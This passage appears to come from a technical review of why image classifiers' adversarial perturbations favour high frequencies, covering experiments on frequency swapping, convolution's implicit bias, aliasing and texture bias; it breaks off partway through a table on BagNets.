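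*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) discusses a case that fits this reasoning, in which a researcher constructed perturbations that did not transfer, and new networks could not learn to classify from them either. Transfer is a weaker test for networks that share training images, as most ImageNet models do, because they can overfit to the same chance patterns.

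### Label information in the high frequencies

Wang and colleagues provided early evidence in 2019 that fine detail predicts labels in real photographs. They split CIFAR-10 pictures into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part, and show eight test pictures for which a ResNet-18 classified the original and the high-frequency part correctly but misclassified the low-frequency part. Eight selected pictures are not enough to establish how common the effect is. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost identical to the original and the high-frequency part is barely visible. Wang and colleagues distinguish the effect from overfitting, since the network had not been trained on these pictures and the fine detail still led it to the right answer.

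They also trained networks on one part only and tested them on complete pictures:

| Radius separating low from high | Trained on the low-frequency part | Trained on the high-frequency part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Guessing gives 10 percent accuracy, so the networks trained on fine detail learned almost nothing that worked on complete pictures. But complete pictures contain strong low frequencies that were absent from these networks' training data, and that mismatch alone could have caused the errors. A fair test of whether fine detail helps predict the label uses the same filter in training and testing. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues ran such a test in 2020. They trained a DenseNet-121 on a mixture of low-pass and high-pass CIFAR-10 pictures, where the high-pass ones kept only the finest quarter of the cosine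 patterns. It classified 57.3 percent of high-pass test pictures correctly.

The same holds for larger photographs. In 2019 Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on severely filtered ImageNet pictures, sorted into 1,000 classes. Accuracy stayed above 50 percent with high-pass filtering that left detail "nearly invisible to humans", and above 30 percent with low-pass filtering that left only blobs of colour. The two filters removed different amounts, so comparing these figures does not show which band is more predictive. As the filtering grew more severe, accuracy fell much faster with the removal of low frequencies than with the removal of high ones.

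Much of the information in an image's fine detail is also available in its coarser content. Yin and colleagues added a low-pass filter to a ResNet-50, keeping only the central 45 by 45 entries of the frequency plane, about 4 percent of the total. The network classified 70.8 percent of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, against 76.2 percent for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, a filter that kept 22 percent of the entries reduced accuracy from 96.3 to 92.4 percent. Removing most fine detail thus lowered accuracy by four to five points. Because standard training rewards only accuracy, it favors networks that use the detail to gain those points. Later models also use both ends of the spectrum. *Same Answer, Different Representations*, the 2026 study of vision-language models, found that removing either low or high frequencies caused failures.

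In 2019, two researchers cited the high-pass result in a published comment on the work of Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues on non-robust features. They argued that models adopt any superficial statistic that predicts the label, that non-robust features are one example of this, and that the field should study more than tiny perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and wrote that they saw the result as complementing their own finding that models rely on useful features even when people can't make sense of them.

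They found that altering only the training images was enough to make standard networks robust, so the data clearly matter. But they do not claim that adversarial examples come purely from the dataset, because some non-robust features may be learnable only by certain architectures.

### From available detail to learned detail

Wang and colleagues showed that if a network classifies a picture correctly but changes its answer when a filter removes the fine detail, then removing the detail is itself an adversarial perturbation. Such a network is not robust on that picture once the attack's limit on perturbation size exceeds the size of the removed detail. The result is exact but narrow, because a standard attack may have a much smaller limit.

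They also tried to make a trained network less sensitive to fine detail by smoothing the filters in its first layer, mixing each weight with its neighbours. With the strongest smoothing, accuracy under a PGD attack limited to 0.03 (about 8/255) rose from 0.3 to 8.6 percent, while clean accuracy fell from 85.6 to 63.1 percent. The gain is small, though the network was not retrained after the smoothing. An adversarially trained network reached 40.3 percent under the same attack.

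In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a ResNet-18 learned low frequencies first. After one pass through the training data, it classified about 40 percent of the training images correctly from their lowest frequencies alone. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, so that no frequency band predicted them, the network no longer learned low frequencies first. Wang and colleagues infer that networks start with low frequencies because those predict the labels more reliably.

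Variance offers a further reason. Training usually proceeds by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss. For a linear classifier with a squared-error loss, the weight of each wave after training time t is approximately

(Δ/v)(1 − e^(−vt)).

At first this is close to Δt, so the classifier starts out like a nearest-centroid classifier. Each weight approaches Δ/v at a speed proportional to the variance. In the cat-and-dog example, the fine wave takes 10,000 times as long as the coarse one to get equally close to its final weight. Long training, or any method that evens out the variances, therefore favours fine detail. Wang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a network's internal signals to a standard spread, has this effect. Networks that used it learned more from high frequencies, and it did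 not always improve accuracy when the training pictures contained only low frequencies.

Networks may not use all the predictive detail in an image. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the lowest-frequency quarter of the cosine patterns from MNIST, and a ResNet-18 trained on what remained still classified 98.7 percent of similarly filtered test digits correctly. Yet networks trained on ordinary MNIST had large margins at high frequencies, so they made little use of the high-frequency information, because the low frequencies were enough to classify the digits.

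*What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) reports a similar pattern on synthetic images whose classes differed in chosen frequency bands. Networks learned the most distinctive frequencies first, whether those were low or high. These "frequency shortcuts" could involve texture or shape, carried over to other test sets, and persisted to some extent in larger models. These results suggest that networks learn fine detail when it separates the classes easily or when coarse structure is not enough to separate them, rather than because of a general bias toward fine detail.

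### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

If the data determine which frequencies a network uses, those frequencies should vary between datasets. Maiya and colleagues tested this in 2021 with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a version of ImageNet with 64×64-pixel images and fewer classes. They compared the average spectra of the networks' gradients during a PGD attack.

On CIFAR-10, the gradients of normally trained networks were concentrated at high frequencies, and adversarial training moved them towards low ones. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, the gradients were already at low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated them further. Attacks confined to one frequency at a time gave consistent results. On normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, high-frequency attacks did more damage than low-frequency ones, and adversarial training reversed this. On the other two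 datasets, adversarial training improved robustness at all frequencies without changing the overall trend.

Maiya and colleagues then measured how much training depends on each band. They divided the 64 cosine patterns of an 8-by-8-pixel block into four bands of sixteen, from coarse to fine. While a network trained, they deleted a random share of the patterns in one band, and afterwards they tested the network on complete pictures. With nine deletion rates and four bands, this took 36 networks per dataset. Deleting 90 percent of the lowest band had very different costs:

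| Dataset | Picture width | Approximate loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 pixels | 2 points |
| TinyImageNet | 64 pixels | 10 points |
| ImageNet | 224 pixels | 35 points |

Deleting most of the highest frequency band had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10. Unlike an ImageNet network, a CIFAR-10 network can apparently learn nearly everything it needs from middle and high frequencies.

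Picture size complicates the comparison, because the lowest band extends to about 8 cycles across a CIFAR-10 picture but 56 across an ImageNet picture. Deleting that band therefore removes much more of an object's detail from ImageNet pictures. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures and concluded that size alone does not explain the differences, but they tested this only for the gradients, not for the accuracy losses. They also found the same gradient patterns in VGG-16 as in ResNet-18, but both are convolutional networks, so the patterns could still reflect a bias that all convolutional networks share.

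A 2025 result does not necessarily conflict with theirs, though it seems to at first. When Chen and colleagues repeated their low-pass filtering experiment on TinyImageNet, the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy again widened as they included higher frequencies. But including higher frequencies also lets in more of the perturbation, so the gap would probably widen even if the perturbation had a flat spectrum.

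Maiya and colleagues varied the balance between low-frequency and high-frequency perturbations in adversarial training, and the effect also depended on the dataset. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, more weight on low frequencies generally improved robustness and reduced clean accuracy, although ImageNet robustness fell sharply when low frequencies received 90 percent of the weight. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose slightly and then dropped steeply as that weight increased, which would be expected if CIFAR-10 networks are more vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations.

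### Swapping low and high frequencies

Datasets differ in many ways besides their spectra, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues instead took a single dataset and changed which frequencies carry the label information. They first checked on artificial data that margins reflect what a network has learned. Each data point had 100 coordinates, and only one direction distinguished the two classes. A trained network had a median margin of 2.5 along that direction and 102 within a set of three uninformative directions.

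For the main experiment, they took the cosine transform of every picture, reversed the order of the entries along both axes and transformed back. This swapped the amount of the coarsest pattern with the amount of the finest, and so on through the spectrum. On a four-pixel strip, the smooth pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes about (0.54, −1.31, 1.31, −0.54). They then trained new networks on these pictures and measured the margins again.

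The swap preserves the Euclidean distance between any two pictures and loses no information, since repeating it restores the original. Each component keeps its class difference and variance, and only its frequency changes. If the training data determine the margins, the small ones should move to the other end of the spectrum, whereas they would stay where they were if convolutional networks were sensitive to a fixed band regardless of their training data.

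Swapping the low and high frequencies of the images moved the small margins from low frequencies to high ones on both MNIST and ImageNet. This test was uninformative on CIFAR-10, where the margins were nearly equal to begin with. However, adversarial training increased the CIFAR-10 margins most at high frequencies, and on the swapped version of CIFAR-10 it increased them most at low frequencies. For the swapped version, the researchers also swapped the set of permitted perturbations, so the attacks used in training were equivalent to the originals.

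The experiment is the best evidence that the data determine which frequencies a network is sensitive to, because the sensitive band moved while the network's design stayed the same. However, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues examined sensitivity only within single networks and did not test whether perturbations transfer between networks trained on swapped pictures.

A second intervention removed fine detail from the CIFAR-10 training pictures, keeping only the coarsest quarter of their cosine patterns. A DenseNet-121 trained on these filtered pictures had large margins at high frequencies and classified 89.7 percent of unfiltered test pictures correctly, against 93.0 percent for ordinary training. An ordinary network also lost its sensitivity to high frequencies when it was trained on the filtered pictures for a few more passes. Training with fine detail added only about three points of accuracy,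 yet the ordinary DenseNet-121 depended on that detail so heavily that it classified just 27.5 percent of filtered pictures correctly.

### What remains for the architecture

The reversed margins did not exactly mirror the originals. With a fully connected network, they would on average mirror exactly, and accuracy would stay the same, if the starting weights were random with no preferred direction and training used ordinary gradient descent. The design of such a network does not encode which pixels are neighbours, so training treats the swapped pictures just as it treats the originals. A convolutional network is built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, so departures from the mirror image may measure what its design contributes.

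Accuracy shows a similar departure:

| Dataset and network | Original pictures | Swapped pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 89.4% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 93.0% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 68.1% |

The eight-point loss on ImageNet is hard to interpret because the researchers stopped that training run after 68 of 90 planned passes to save computing time and did not tune its settings. The CIFAR-10 networks trained equally long on both versions and lost only one to two points. Adversarial training made the difference larger. Under equivalent attacks, the three CIFAR-10 networks were 50 to 55 percent accurate on the original pictures and 36 to 42 percent accurate on the swapped ones. Convolutional networks can evidently use label information at either end of the spectrum, but they seem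 to learn robust features more easily from pictures with the usual smooth structure.

In the low-pass experiment, the training images contain no energy at the removed frequencies, so the class difference and the variance are both zero there and Δ/v is undefined. The data therefore permit any sensitivity to those frequencies, and the networks' insensitivity to them must come from an inductive bias of the network and its training.

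Networks trained on the same images differ in how much they depend on fine detail. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested three ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on low-pass images, VGG-19 classified 61.4 percent correctly, ResNet-18 47.0 percent and DenseNet-121 27.5 percent. DenseNet-121 was the most accurate of the three on complete images, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each network had learned. Because the three networks had the same training data, the difference in reliance must come from the networks themselves or how they were trained.

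## How convolutional architecture favours high frequencies

Two networks that can compute exactly the same functions can still learn different ones from the same images. Linear networks are the clearest example. A linear network computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, β · x, however many layers it has, so its architecture affects only which β training selects.

### Weights that use few frequencies

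Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, compared two kinds of linear network with L layers. In a fully connected network, each value in a layer has its own weight for every value in the layer before. In their convolutional network, L − 1 layers slide a filter as wide as the input around a strip whose ends join up, and a fully connected layer adds up the results. Either network can produce any β. If one β classifies all the training examples correctly, many others do too, and training settles on one of them. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, among the β that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side of zero:

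- a fully connected network of any depth approaches the one with the smallest Euclidean norm;
- a convolutional network approaches one with a low total of |b|^(2/L), summed over all waves, where b is the amount of each wave in β.

The second penalty arises because a convolution multiplies each wave by a number, so the amount of a wave in β is a product of L numbers, one from each layer. Gradient descent on such data favours layers whose weights have a small sum of squares. Two layers can produce 9 as 3 × 3, with squares summing to 9 + 9 = 18, or as 1 × 9, with squares summing to 1 + 81 = 82. The sum is always smallest when the factors are equal in size. If the amount of the wave is b, each factor then has size |b|^(1/L), and their squares sum to L|b|^(2/L).

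This penalty favours a β made of few waves. A β with 0.71 of each of two waves has the same Euclidean norm as a β with 1 of a single wave, so a fully connected network favours neither. In a convolutional network, the penalty for the two-wave version is 1.41 times as large with two layers and 1.68 times as large with four. The penalty does not depend on whether the waves have high or low frequencies, so the training pictures determine which frequencies β contains.

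The proof assumes that the loss falls to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) removed some of these assumptions. For networks with more than two layers, the theorem guarantees only a point where no small change to β lowers the penalty to first order, which may not be the lowest point overall.

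Faghri (2022), in *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*, connects this preference to robustness for linear models. The fully connected network reaches the largest possible Euclidean margin, while the two-layer convolutional network reaches the largest margin against attacks that limit the amplitude of each frequency component. The convolutional network therefore usually has a smaller Euclidean margin, so architecture can make a classifier easier to fool under a Euclidean limit without favouring any particular frequency band.

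### Small filters have broad spectra

The filters in practical networks are usually only a few pixels wide, a case that Gunasekar and colleagues left open. A small filter cannot isolate a single wave. Take the filter that replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours. If w is the angle by which a wave advances from one pixel to the next, the filter multiplies the wave by

(1 + 2 cos w) / 3.

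Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours along a row multiplies a ripple of frequency w by (1 + 2 cos w)/3. This factor is 1 for a uniform picture (w = 0) and falls to zero at two thirds of the highest frequency. At the highest frequency (w = π), the filter averages −1, 1 and −1 to get −1/3. So although it is meant to smooth the picture, it lets through a third of the finest ripple, with the sign reversed.

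This is an example of the uncertainty principle, which states that a pattern confined to a small region must be spread over many frequencies. A filter with a single weight passes every frequency equally. On a strip of 32 pixels, a filter with three adjacent weights can completely block at most two of the 32 frequencies, while a filter as wide as the strip can block 31.

A small high-pass filter is no more selective than a small low-pass one. The filter (1, 2, 1)/4 multiplies a wave of frequency w by (1 + cos w)/2, and (−1, 2, −1)/4 multiplies it by (1 − cos w)/2. The first removes the highest-frequency wave and the second removes uniform brightness, but both halve the amplitude of a wave in the middle of the frequency range. More generally, reversing the sign of every second weight in a filter swaps its responses to high and low frequencies without changing its size, so small size alone does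 not favour high frequencies over low ones.

A broad spectrum still contains proportionally more high frequencies than a photograph's. Small filters could therefore make a network's weights finer-grained than natural images, but this alone gives no reason to expect them to be finer-grained than noise.

### Testing the theorem on local convolutions

In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) state a stronger claim as a theorem, that concentrating each filter in a smaller region moves the energy of β towards high frequencies. Neither of the two steps in their proof establishes this.

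The first step is to choose a stretch of pixels and a band of low frequencies. By the uncertainty principle, the share of a filter outside the stretch plus its share outside the band must be at least some constant. Shrinking the filter reduces its share outside the stretch, so the minimum share at high frequencies goes up. However, a filter's high-frequency share may already be well above this minimum, in which case it need not rise. The same argument applied to a band of high frequencies shows that shrinking the filter also raises the minimum share at low frequencies.

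The second step extends the result from one filter to a stack of filters. Ortega Caro and colleagues bound the stack's low-frequency share by the product of the individual filters' shares, which would make the share shrink with every added layer. But the inequality they use holds for amounts of energy, not for shares of it. The three-pixel average, for example, has about 92 percent of its energy in the lower half of the frequency range. Under the bound, two such averages in a row could have at most 85 percent there (0.92 × 0.92). They actually have 99 percent, because smoothing twice removes more fine detail than smoothing once.

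The β in the theorem also leaves out the final fully connected layer, which is as wide as the image and can strengthen or weaken any frequency. With that layer included, even a network with one-pixel filters can produce any β. A preference for some frequencies must then come from the penalty on the weights, as it does with full-width filters.

*Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm* (Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar, 2021) derives this penalty for networks with one convolutional layer. With one-pixel filters it is the ordinary Euclidean penalty, and with full-width filters it is the penalty that favours few waves. For filters K pixels wide, it stays within a factor of √K of a Euclidean penalty, or 1.73 for three pixels. Networks with small filters should therefore behave much like fully connected ones in this respect.

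A two-pixel filter shows why a preference for small weights doesn't favour high frequencies. A filter (p, q) with p² + q² = 1 multiplies the energy of a wave of frequency w by 1 + 2pq cos w. If p and q have the same sign, the filter passes low frequencies more strongly, so the final layer can use them with smaller weights. If the signs are opposite, the same is true of high frequencies, and training can produce either kind of filter.

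Yun and colleagues found which way it goes for a single training example. If neighbouring pixels are positively correlated, the learned β is a low-pass-filtered copy of the example, and if they are negatively correlated, it is a high-pass-filtered copy. Take the strip (4, 2, 4, 2) with the label +1. The products of neighbouring pixels add up to 32, which is positive, so β is proportional to twice the strip plus its two neighbouring shifts:

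(8, 4, 8, 4) + (2, 4, 2, 4) + (2, 4, 2, 4) = (12, 12, 12, 12).

The fine ripple has vanished. With a one-pixel filter, β would be proportional to the strip and keep the ripple. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so in this simple setting a small filter favours low frequencies.

These results cover linear networks with one convolutional layer. *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks* (2021) extends the full-width theorem to symmetries other than translation, but leaves small filters and nonlinear layers as open problems. The behaviour of deeper networks has to be studied by experiment.

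### Hidden class signals

Ortega Caro and colleagues trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10:

1. fully connected networks;
2. convolutional networks with full-width filters;
3. convolutional networks with small filters;
4. locally connected networks, which also have small filters but learn separate weights for each position in the picture.

To find out which frequencies each network could learn from, they hid a random pattern in every training and test picture. Each class had its own pattern, confined to one ring of the frequency plane. A network that learned to detect these patterns could classify almost perfectly. Without the patterns, the linear networks were 35 to 41 percent accurate.

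All the linear networks learned the low-frequency signal and reached nearly 100 percent. The other two signals separated them:

| Linear network | Middle signal, one hidden layer | Middle signal, three hidden layers | High signal, one hidden layer | High signal, three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 41.5% | 46.4% | 41.4% | 41.2% |
| Full-width convolution | 41.0% | 39.8% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
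| Small filters, not shared | 44.4% | 47.4% | 46.2% | 54.7% |
| Small convolution | 50.0% | 94.2% | 53.6% | 98.5% |

Small convolutions clearly helped, especially in deeper networks. The networks with equally small but unshared filters did much worse, so using the same filter everywhere matters as well as filter size.

Small convolutions had nearly as large an advantage in the middle band, so the result is not specific to high frequencies. The researchers made the high signal a hundred times weaker than the middle one and a thousand times weaker than the low one, to match the natural strength of pictures in each band. Networks can therefore be compared fairly only within a band, and the result does not show that these networks prefer high frequencies to low ones. The low signal was too easy to reveal any differences between networks.

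In another version, the signal occupied a random tenth of all the entries in the frequency plane. This time the researchers also tested nonlinear networks:

| Nonlinear network | No signal | Scattered signal |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 48.5% | 54.9% |
| Full-width convolution | 52.4% | 87.2% |
| Small convolution | 56.7% | 97.8% |

The gain for full-width convolutions fits the theory of Gunasekar and colleagues, since a network that favours few waves should be good at finding a signal carried by few waves. The larger gain for small convolutions needs another explanation, because in the linear networks their weights were the least sparse in frequency, as the uncertainty principle suggests. The magnitudes of the waves in β summed to about 1,600 for full-width convolutions, 2,230 for fully connected networks and 2,620 for small convolutions, with similar Euclidean norms.

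One possible explanation is that training a small filter changes its response to many frequencies at once. If the filter learns to amplify one useful frequency, it also amplifies nearby frequencies, including some that are very faint in the images. A full-width filter can adjust its response to each frequency separately, so its response to faint frequencies may hardly change during training. Small filters could therefore pick up weak signals throughout the spectrum, most of which are at high frequencies in photographs.

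### Perturbations from different architectures

Similarly, perturbations computed on the networks with small convolutions had more high-frequency energy, and the difference grew with depth. The effect was weaker in locally connected networks. Ortega Caro and colleagues also varied the filter width from 3 to 32 pixels in linear networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The narrower the filters, the larger the high-frequency share of the network's weights. That experiment measured weights rather than perturbations, and the spectra of the two are only loosely similar, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.50 across the architectures.

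The results on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, were much the same, but on MNIST the perturbations had similar spectra across architectures. Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute this to a lack of useful high-frequency information in handwritten digits. The filtered-digit experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggests instead that the information is there but networks don't need it. On either explanation, whether small convolutions lead to high-frequency perturbations depends on the data. They make a network more likely to use fine detail that helps with the task.

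Ortega Caro and colleagues tested more modern designs by training three vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide, to about 80 percent accuracy. They compared these with a ResNet-18 that they stopped training at the same accuracy. Stopping there matters because a ResNet-18's perturbations become finer-grained as training goes on. All three transformers had lower-frequency perturbations than the ResNet-18, and the transformers with smaller patches had higher-frequency perturbations than those with larger patches.

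A vision transformer contains something like a convolution, because its first layer applies the same weights to every patch of the image. Giving each patch its own weights moved the perturbations to even lower frequencies. Two of the three modified transformers were less accurate than the originals, which could have contributed to the shift. The pair with 4-pixel patches is the best comparison because their accuracies were nearly equal, at 80.1 and 80.2 percent.

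The architecture changed the frequencies of the perturbations but had little effect on how often they worked. PGD with a max-norm limit of 8/255 succeeded on at least 99.7 percent of images against every transformer and on 100 percent against the convolutional and fully connected networks. The finding about frequencies may not hold for larger images, since Krishnamachari and colleagues found an ImageNet transformer that was sensitive to middle and high frequencies.

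### Spectral bias concerns a different frequency

Ortega Caro and colleagues tracked how adversarial perturbations against a ResNet-18 changed as it trained on CIFAR-10. Early on, the perturbations were large and mostly low-frequency, and later they became smaller and finer-grained. The researchers link this to the F-principle, or spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones.

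"Frequency" in spectral bias refers to how quickly the network's output changes as the whole input changes, not to how quickly brightness changes across one picture. Consider two functions of a four-pixel strip:

f(x) = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄

g(x) = sin(100(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)).

The function f depends only on the finest ripple on the strip, and it changes at a constant rate as one strip gradually turns into another. The function g depends only on overall brightness, the lowest spatial frequency, but it swings up and down with tiny changes in brightness. Spectral bias favours f over g because f varies more slowly as the input changes, even though it uses the higher spatial frequency.

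The spatial frequencies in an image and the frequency of the function a network learns are related through the data. The amplitudes of high spatial frequencies vary little between photographs, so a classifier that relies on them has an output that changes steeply in those directions. Spectral bias can therefore delay the use of fine detail, but only because photographs have this spectrum. It does not explain why a trained network would favour high spatial frequencies.

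### Directions that a network can learn from

Another way to isolate the effect of architecture is to give every frequency the same chance to be useful. *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) did this with artificial 32-by-32 pictures. The researchers chose one wave, added it to the pictures of one class and subtracted it from those of the other. All the remaining waves contained only random noise, with a standard deviation three times the strength of the signal. They made 10,000 training pictures for each chosen wave and trained a new network on each set.

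A linear classifier could solve this task well, but the convolutional networks solved it only for some waves. On the datasets built with other waves, networks such as DenseNet-121 classified nearly all the training pictures correctly, but they had memorised the noise and did badly on new pictures. Since the datasets were equivalent apart from the choice of wave, the differences in performance must come from the networks and their training.

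Each architecture had its own pattern of easy and difficult waves, and accuracy did not simply rise or fall with frequency. Removing the pooling layers, which shrink the picture by summarising small groups of values, made accuracy much more even across frequencies.

Their analysis of average pooling explains how this can happen. When a layer halves the length of a strip, pairs of waves become indistinguishable, such as one at a quarter of the highest frequency and one at three quarters. Averaging neighbouring pixels first lets through 92 percent of the coarser wave and 38 percent of the finer one. A class signal in the coarser wave therefore stands out well against noise from the finer one, whereas noise from the coarser wave largely drowns out a signal in the finer one. Even where no information is lost, a network can take longer to learn from waves that pooling weakens. Average pooling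 by itself thus favours low frequencies.

Waves are only one possible set of patterns, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also looked for the patterns that suit each architecture best. They repeatedly gave a network random weights and computed the gradient of its output with respect to the picture, then ranked directions by how large the gradients were along them on average. They call these neural anisotropy directions. Finding them requires no training and no pictures from a real dataset, so the ranking depends only on the architecture and its random starting weights. Networks learned best from signals in the top-ranked directions, and accuracy fell steadily down the ranking.

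The top directions for a ResNet-18 combined many separate frequencies, and those for a DenseNet-121 did not run in order from low to high. This is evidence against a simple bias towards fine detail that all convolutional networks share. If the top directions are a "signature" of each architecture, as the researchers describe them, they may help explain both why perturbations transfer between convolutional networks and why that transfer is incomplete.

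Two experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that these preferences matter for real pictures. The first added an artificial class signal to the training pictures and tested a ResNet-18 on unaltered ones. The network learned little else and did badly on the test when the signal was in a top-ranked direction, but largely ignored the signal and learned the ordinary features when it was near the bottom of the ranking. The second experiment reversed the ranking within each picture, moving the content of the top direction to the bottom one and so on. Several networks still fitted the training set almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was much lower. By contrast, reversing the order of spatial frequencies lowered the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks by only one to two points. An architecture's preferences are evidently strong, but "low" and "high" frequency describe them poorly.

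### Striding, pooling and aliasing

Convolutional networks often shrink a picture by striding, or computing a filter's output at only every second position. If the picture isn't blurred first, striding can turn fine detail into coarse structure, an effect called aliasing. For example, keeping the first of each pair of pixels turns the strip (4, 2, 4, 2) into (4, 4). If an attacker adds the fine ripple (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), the result is (4.5, 4.5), and later layers receive the same input as if the whole strip had been brightened by 0.5. Averaging each pair instead would give (3, 3) with or without the attack.

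Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, found that an image classifier let aliasing occur in its intermediate layers, even though its filters could in principle have learned to blur before striding.

Striding also adds high frequencies to the gradient. Suppose the gradient at the two remaining pixels is (1, 1). The skipped pixels had no influence on the output, so the gradient for the original strip is (1, 0, 1, 0). This equals

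½ (1, 1, 1, 1) + ½ (1, −1, 1, −1),

with half its energy at the lowest frequency and half at the highest. With averaging, the gradient would be (½, ½, ½, ½) and would have no fine ripple. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each group, has an effect like striding, except that the positions of the zeros depend on the picture. In an overlapping filter the gaps can fill in unevenly and leave a checkerboard. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* describes the same problem in networks that generate images, which use this operation to enlarge a picture.

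Measurements on trained networks are consistent with this. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) reports that the gradient's spectrum shifted abruptly at each max-pooling step between the blocks of a ResNet, and that max pooling produced more high-frequency power than average pooling. Max pooling therefore adds high frequencies to the gradient, and gradient-based attacks should pass them on to the perturbation.

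To see how far aliasing makes networks vulnerable, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, added blurring before the shrinking steps. They also changed the ReLU, the operation that sets negative values to zero, because its sharp corner creates new high frequencies. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD with a max-norm limit was:

| Network | Clean pictures | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 |
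|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Blurred input only | 90.8% | 29.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Reduced aliasing throughout | 87.4% | 61.7% | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.6% | 74.7% | 63.9% | 42.1% |

Reducing aliasing greatly improved accuracy against the smallest perturbations, much more than blurring the input once did. Little of this benefit remained at 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The changes also lowered clean accuracy more on larger images. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 66.6 to 48.5 percent, while accuracy at 2/255 rose from 4.0 to 21.8 percent.

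Reduced aliasing may not account for all of the improvement. Blurring inside the network both removes fine detail and prevents it from turning into coarse structure, and either effect could make the network harder to fool. The modified ReLU also leaves at least 60 percent of the values unchanged apart from a constant shift, which limits how much it can distort a signal. On the ResNet-50, blurring without this modification was considerably less effective.

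Adversarial training on single-step perturbations sometimes collapses, leaving a network that resists the single-step attack but not iterated ones. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) reports that aliasing increased when this happened. Aliasing may contribute to the collapse, but the collapse could instead have caused the aliasing.

If aliasing contributes to transfer, a perturbation should work best on target models that shrink the image the same way the source model does, because shrinking makes the same waves indistinguishable in both. Blurring before the shrinking steps in the target should then reduce transfer. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba attacked each network using its own gradients, so their results leave this prediction untested.

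## Texture bias and its relation to high frequencies

Frequency measurements cannot show whether networks recognise objects by texture or by shape, so other researchers have tested this directly. Their best-known finding is that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. These experiments measure something different from frequency bias, although their result seems to support the idea that adversarial perturbations transfer because networks rely on fine detail.

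### Cue-conflict images

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. By this definition, a picture filled with bottles is a texture, although a single bottle is an object. The paper defines shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline.

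Four ImageNet networks recognised silhouettes and line drawings much less often than people did. This is weak evidence of texture bias, because such pictures are unlike the photographs the networks were trained on. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made cue-conflict images, which look more natural and combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. They made 1,280 of these from 160 photographs of objects and 48 texture images, using style transfer, which adjusts an image until its layout matches one picture and its texture statistics match another. All four networks had classified every source picture correctly, so they could recognise either cue by itself.

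Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The shape score counts only the answers that name either the shape or the texture, and gives the percentage of these that name the shape:

| Who classified the pictures | Shape score |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People often named the shape even when the researchers told them to ignore it and name the texture. The networks' texture bias was less pronounced when the researchers filled silhouettes with texture instead of using style transfer, so the size of the bias depends partly on how the pictures combine shape and texture.

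### Stylized-ImageNet

To test whether convolutional networks can rely on shape, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the new dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, local texture no longer predicts the label, but the object's overall shape mostly survives. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape score of 81 percent. Because the architecture was unchanged, they attributed the usual texture bias to the ImageNet pictures.

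They also trained BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of a picture and not the relations between distant parts. The table gives the percentage of test pictures for which the correct label was among a network's top five answers:

| Network | Patch width | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No added limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |
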